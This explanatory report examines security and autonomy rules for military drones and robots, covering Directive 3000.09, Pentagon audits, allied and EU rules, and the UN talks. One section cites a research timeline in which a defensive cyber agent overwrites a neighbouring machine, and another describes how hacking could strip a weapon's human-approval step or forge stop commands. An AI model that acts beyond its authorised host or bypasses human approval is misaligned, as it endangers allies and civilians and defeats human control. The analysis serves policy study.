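An army that flies a scout drone above a convoy has to convince its own officials that the drone is secure enough to use, and decide what the drone's software may do without human approval. The most detailed public rules on security are American, and the best known covers only weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive binds the whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it because it is policy rather than law.

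The directive's definition of "failure" covers cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration as well as ordinary malfunctions. A crewless boat that fires at the wrong ship has therefore failed whether someone falsified its position or its sensor broke. Designers have to reduce the risk of such unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure.

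Engineers have to build cybersecurity and tamper protection into the weapon, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. If the weapon uses AI, the design has to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Repeated cyber tests have to verify that the weapon can survive in "contested cyberspace", whichever purchasing route the programme took. Later software changes require more tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

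Developers also have to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. This helps them fix newly discovered flaws, but a fast update channel also gives attackers a way in. The hackers reached such a channel when they broke into the servers for Russia's 1001 drone firmware.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer fits. In a war like Ukraine's, where jamming and spoofing methods change constantly, the same drone could need several new reviews.

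Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A drone that protected a convoy by jamming incoming drones could probably qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so cyber tests are still required. A provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI legislation would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

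### Robots and software outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the reconnaissance quadcopter or the driverless supply truck in earlier examples. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. This exclusion probably covers many attack drones on fibre-optic cables.

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". That exclusion seems to cover a defensive agent such as AICA, so the directive's rules on human judgment would not govern the agent when it runs on an unarmed truck. If the same agent ran on an armed drone, testers would presumably have to examine it as part of the weapon's software.

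Despite these exclusions, the Pentagon's general cybersecurity instruction still covers the truck's computers. But the rules don't require a senior review of what its defensive agent may do on its own.

### A revision that is due

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the annual review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

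The memorandum also orders the national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This affects remote updates to robots, because a manufacturer that can send new software to drones in the field can disable or modify them unless the army controls which updates the drones accept.

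Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would make the senior review a legal requirement and require that operators have ways to intervene. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could improve the sparse record of military robot takeovers, if testers can tell an attack from a malfunction and someone outside the programme can read the entries.

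### Security rules for American military systems in general

In September 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It replaces a framework that the department says relied too much on static checklists and manual work, left systems vulnerable and slowed their delivery. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten tenets include automation, continuous monitoring and cyber survivability, the military's term for cyber resilience in weapons.

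Continuous monitoring makes sense because a certificate is little evidence about software that has changed since it was issued. But the announcement describes "real-time dashboards", and a drone can't send data to one while keeping radio silence. It would have to record its own state and report after landing, which works only if it lands in friendly territory. The announcement also sets no pass mark, such as a maximum time for a drone to recover from a specified attack.

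The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a separate scheme, remains in force, according to Akin's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025). It checks how contractors protect sensitive information on their own networks, so a contractor could pass and still deliver drones that all share one built-in key.

Older requirements for cyber survivability have become harder to trace. Directive 3000.09 refers designers to the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the military's former process for approving requirements. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to that process, so the revised directive will need to refer to something else.

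A 2019 law also forbids the Pentagon to buy drones made in China or drones with certain Chinese parts, including flight controllers, radios and cameras. The Blue UAS list names small drone models that have passed a check against this law and a cybersecurity assessment, so units don't have to repeat the work. Buying from the list reduces the risk that a rival government controls the supplier. It gives less assurance about ordinary flaws, because an American flight controller can also have a faulty parser, and the assessment covers only the version examined.

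### NATO, British and European rules

Public NATO and British texts focus more on human responsibility than on testable security. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, NATO's principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, while Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 refers to "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles also say that AI should be secure and robust throughout its life, and that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The principles are a political commitment, and each ally decides how to carry them out.

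Since 2023 the British Ministry of Defence's Secure by Design policy has made programme teams responsible for security throughout a system's life, instead of relying on a single accreditation. The reasoning resembles that of the American construct.

European Union law contains the strictest binding duties, but mostly for civilian products. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to design connected products securely and handle vulnerabilities after sale. It exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. A four-legged robot sold to warehouses may therefore have to meet European security law, but an army buying one designed solely for soldiers has to write equivalent duties into the contract.

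| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | American weapons with autonomous functions | Cybersecurity, protection against tampering, repeated cyber tests | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Risk Management Construct | American military systems | Security in five phases, with continuous monitoring | Departmental framework |
| US ban on Chinese drones and parts | Drones the Pentagon buys | Permitted origin of the drone and its critical parts | Law |
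| Joint Service Publication 936 | British military AI | Appropriate human oversight | Ministry policy |
| NATO principles | Allies' military AI | Security, human responsibility, ability to deactivate | Political commitment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, except those solely for defence | Secure design and handling of vulnerabilities | Law |

### What auditors found in the contracts

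A cybersecurity rule has little effect on a robot unless the contract requires the manufacturer to follow it. Pentagon guidance warns programmes that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five acquisition programmes and found that three of the contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them.

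The five contracts were for a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile, according to Defense Daily. The government later added requirements to the three deficient contracts. None of the five contracts' cyber requirements had acceptance criteria, which decide whether the government accepts or rejects the work. According to HSToday, contractors told the auditors that calls for bids often contained phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which gave them too little information to design anything.

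A testable requirement would name the attack, the result and the number of trials, as in the earlier example of a drone that has to regain stable flight within half a second. A senior defence official told GAO that standardising such requirements is difficult. This is believable because a missile and a ship face different attacks and can tolerate different interruptions. However, it is a better explanation for why there is no standard clause than for why there is no clause at all.

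Five programmes are a small sample, and the contracts predate 2021, but the more recent follow-up is not very reassuring. The Air Force already had guidance on putting cyber requirements into contracts, and the Army issued its own in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy told GAO that it expected to finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO recommended it.

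Tests of the weapons themselves gave worse results. GAO reported in 2018 that the Pentagon's testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system under development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, programme staff had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, although the testers had less time and money than a hostile state would.

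GAO found in 2021 that programmes were doing more cyber testing, and doing it earlier, so those results may no longer be typical. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether they are, because detailed findings are usually classified. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would give the same office the job of checking how autonomous weapons perform against adaptive enemies.

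### Should a cheap drone need a security review?

The United States has tried to buy small drones much faster. In July 2025 Hegseth told the armed forces to treat them as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and allowed colonels and Navy captains to approve purchases. He also withdrew policies that had restricted buying, and moved the Blue UAS list to a larger agency so that the list could include more models. The ban on Chinese parts remained in force. Commanders now make more of the security decisions. They know what they need, but seldom have anyone who can examine firmware.

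Supporters of faster approval have a good argument. A drone that explodes after a 20-minute flight gives an intruder little time, and a model that waits a year for approval may reach the front after the enemy has learned to jam it. Units without drones also suffer losses, which don't appear in any record of cyber incidents. Approvals for weapons that can bring down drones are lengthy too, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's process.

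The opposing argument is that although each drone is expendable, the firmware, update server, ground station and perhaps the keys it shares with other drones remain in use after it explodes. If the hackers who reached the 1001 servers had altered an update without anyone noticing, the low price of each Russian drone would not have limited the damage.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the order matters. Suppose an army uses 2,000 drones of one model a month, so a security review that takes a month costs it 2,000 drone missions. Let p be the chance that the model has a flaw with which an enemy could disable the entire order. If the review would certainly find that flaw, then for an order of 30,000 drones it is worth doing when:

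30,000 × p > 2,000, or p > 6.7 per cent

If the review would find only half of such flaws, the threshold doubles to about 13 per cent. For an order of only 2,500 drones, the threshold is 80 per cent even with a perfect review, so the army should probably skip the delay.

Under a plan the Pentagon announced in December 2025, its Drone Dominance Program would go from buying 30,000 drones from 12 suppliers in the first phase to buying 150,000 from five in the last. The average order per supplier would rise from 2,500 drones to 30,000, so a light review that is sensible at the start could be reckless by the end.

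The calculation also gives every lost mission equal weight. An enemy with a way to disable a fleet would probably save it for an important day, which strengthens the case for checking. But soldiers need not always wait for the review to get drones. An army could buy a small batch at once, examine it while soldiers use it, and make the large order depend on the result.

The first checks should cover the parts whose failure would affect every drone: whether each drone has its own key, whether it accepts only signed updates, and whether the signing key is kept away from the distribution server. Engineers can check these much faster than they could examine all the software. They can also reuse the results for other models with the same parts, a practice the new construct encourages and calls reciprocity.

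It is less clear who would order such checks. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a manager for uncrewed systems who answers directly to the top of the department. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes officials still trying to settle its form two months later.

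### What an agent may do on its own robot

None of the public rules described here lists the actions that a defensive agent may take without human involvement. The legal question is fairly simple when the agent acts only on its own robot, because the army owns the computers and can authorise changes to them in advance. It is harder to decide which commander should accept the consequences.

Isolating a component is the easiest action to delegate, because an agent that cuts off a video program by mistake can reconnect it a minute later. The permission should still depend on what the component is doing at that moment. Cutting off the camera on an armed drone in its final dive could make the drone miss and hit something else, so the agent would need a rule for safely ending the attack first.

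Aborting a mission is harder to undo, since soldiers may be relying on the drone for warning. A commander can decide beforehand how much evidence justifies turning back, and could reasonably require more for a drone protecting a patrol than for one mapping an empty field. The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further instructions from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

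If the enemy captures a drone, erasing its keys protects every other robot, but erasing them on a false alarm leaves the drone unable to authenticate its own operator. The drone may also be unable to read its records, which could conflict with the Senate draft, which would require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. A design could meet both needs by sending a copy of the records home while the link works, or by encrypting them with a key that only headquarters can use. The person who authorises the drone before take-off to erase its keys should also decide what counts as capture, because if loss of signal alone counted, a jammer could disable the drone permanently.

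### Acting on someone else's computer

An agent might trace malware to a computer outside its vehicle and be able to shut that computer down. Kott and Stump would restrict destructive actions to the agent's own host, which also avoids most of the legal problems. In De Lucia and colleagues' timeline, however, the agent overwrites a neighbouring machine. If that machine belonged to another NATO country, the agent would have altered an ally's military equipment without permission. Allies could agree to such repairs in advance, but they would have to specify which machines and actions the agreement covers and what evidence the agent would need.

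Interfering with an unknown computer is much more dangerous, because attackers often work through machines they have hijacked. The traffic may come from a hospital in a country that has no part in the war. Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. France has said that a foreign state's cyber operation can violate this authority merely by penetrating French systems. Britain accepts that sovereignty matters but has argued that no separate rule forbids every such intrusion. An agent that entered a computer in another country could therefore break international law in one NATO ally's view but not in another's.

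Attacking a computer that belongs to the enemy's armed forces during a war may well be lawful. The attacker still has to distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive civilian harm, which would be difficult for an agent with only a network address and a few suspicious packets to go on. American cyber operations outside the military's own networks also need authority from the president and the defense secretary. The presidential policy on delegating that authority is classified, so outsiders can't tell how far down the chain of command it may be delegated.

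Even a legal action can lead to escalation. The other country's defenders would see an intrusion from a foreign military and might not believe that it was meant to protect a truck. Their own agent could respond within seconds, before either government knew about the first exchange. A third country could provoke such a conflict by attacking the truck through the other country's computers.

For these reasons, an agent on a robot should be able to block traffic from an outside computer but not enter it. Blocking stops most of the harm at the robot's own boundary, and a team with legal authority can investigate later. The attacker keeps control of the outside computer and may use it to attack another truck, which is a real military loss but a smaller one than an accidental attack on a neutral country.

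### Human control without a working link

The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A person can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the target, the area and the time limit, so the standard doesn't require an operator to control a weapon constantly.

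The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version does not state this requirement, so designers have to infer it from the definitions. These lead to much the same result, since a weapon with a mode in which it is meant to choose targets no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

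Even a clear rule can become uncertain during a flight. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it isn't clear whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. An operator could decide if the link still worked. Otherwise, the cautious design is to give the approval an expiry time and make the drones break off if they can no longer match the scene to the order.

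These rules barely address the risk that a cyberattack could remove a weapon's need for human approval. Some drones could carry out a whole attack alone, but their makers or users require an operator to approve each target. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way, according to Just Security. If only a software setting enforces the approval, an attacker who changes it could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The code that enforces approval should therefore have the strongest isolation on the drone, and perhaps a proof of the kind the Little Bird's engineers used.

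The Senate draft's methods for intervention and manual control would help while the radio works, but an attacker who can forge the stop command can also halt the weapon. Attackers can also falsify the video on the operator's screen. An operator who approves a target from that video has formally exercised judgment, but based on false information from the enemy.

### Hacking in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards that include "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principles aren't binding, and because this one only calls on states to consider safeguards, a state could comply by discussing the risk and then buying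 a drone unchanged.

States disagree mainly over whether to negotiate binding rules at all. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that a draft text was ready to serve as the basis for negotiations. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred national measures to a treaty. In September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported diplomats' doubts that the expert talks would produce agreement. States met again from 16 to 20 November to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Just before that meeting, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries looked set to oppose opening negotiations on binding rules. The talks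 work by consensus, so either country can block a decision.

Hacking complicates the case for a treaty and the case for relying on national reviews. A treaty could require a person to approve each attack, but that would give limited protection if an intruder could forge the approval. National reviews can examine the software more closely than any treaty body could, but other countries have to take the results on trust. To verify that a drone always waits for its operator's approval, inspectors would need to see its code, and few armies would show that to a rival that might later try to hack it.
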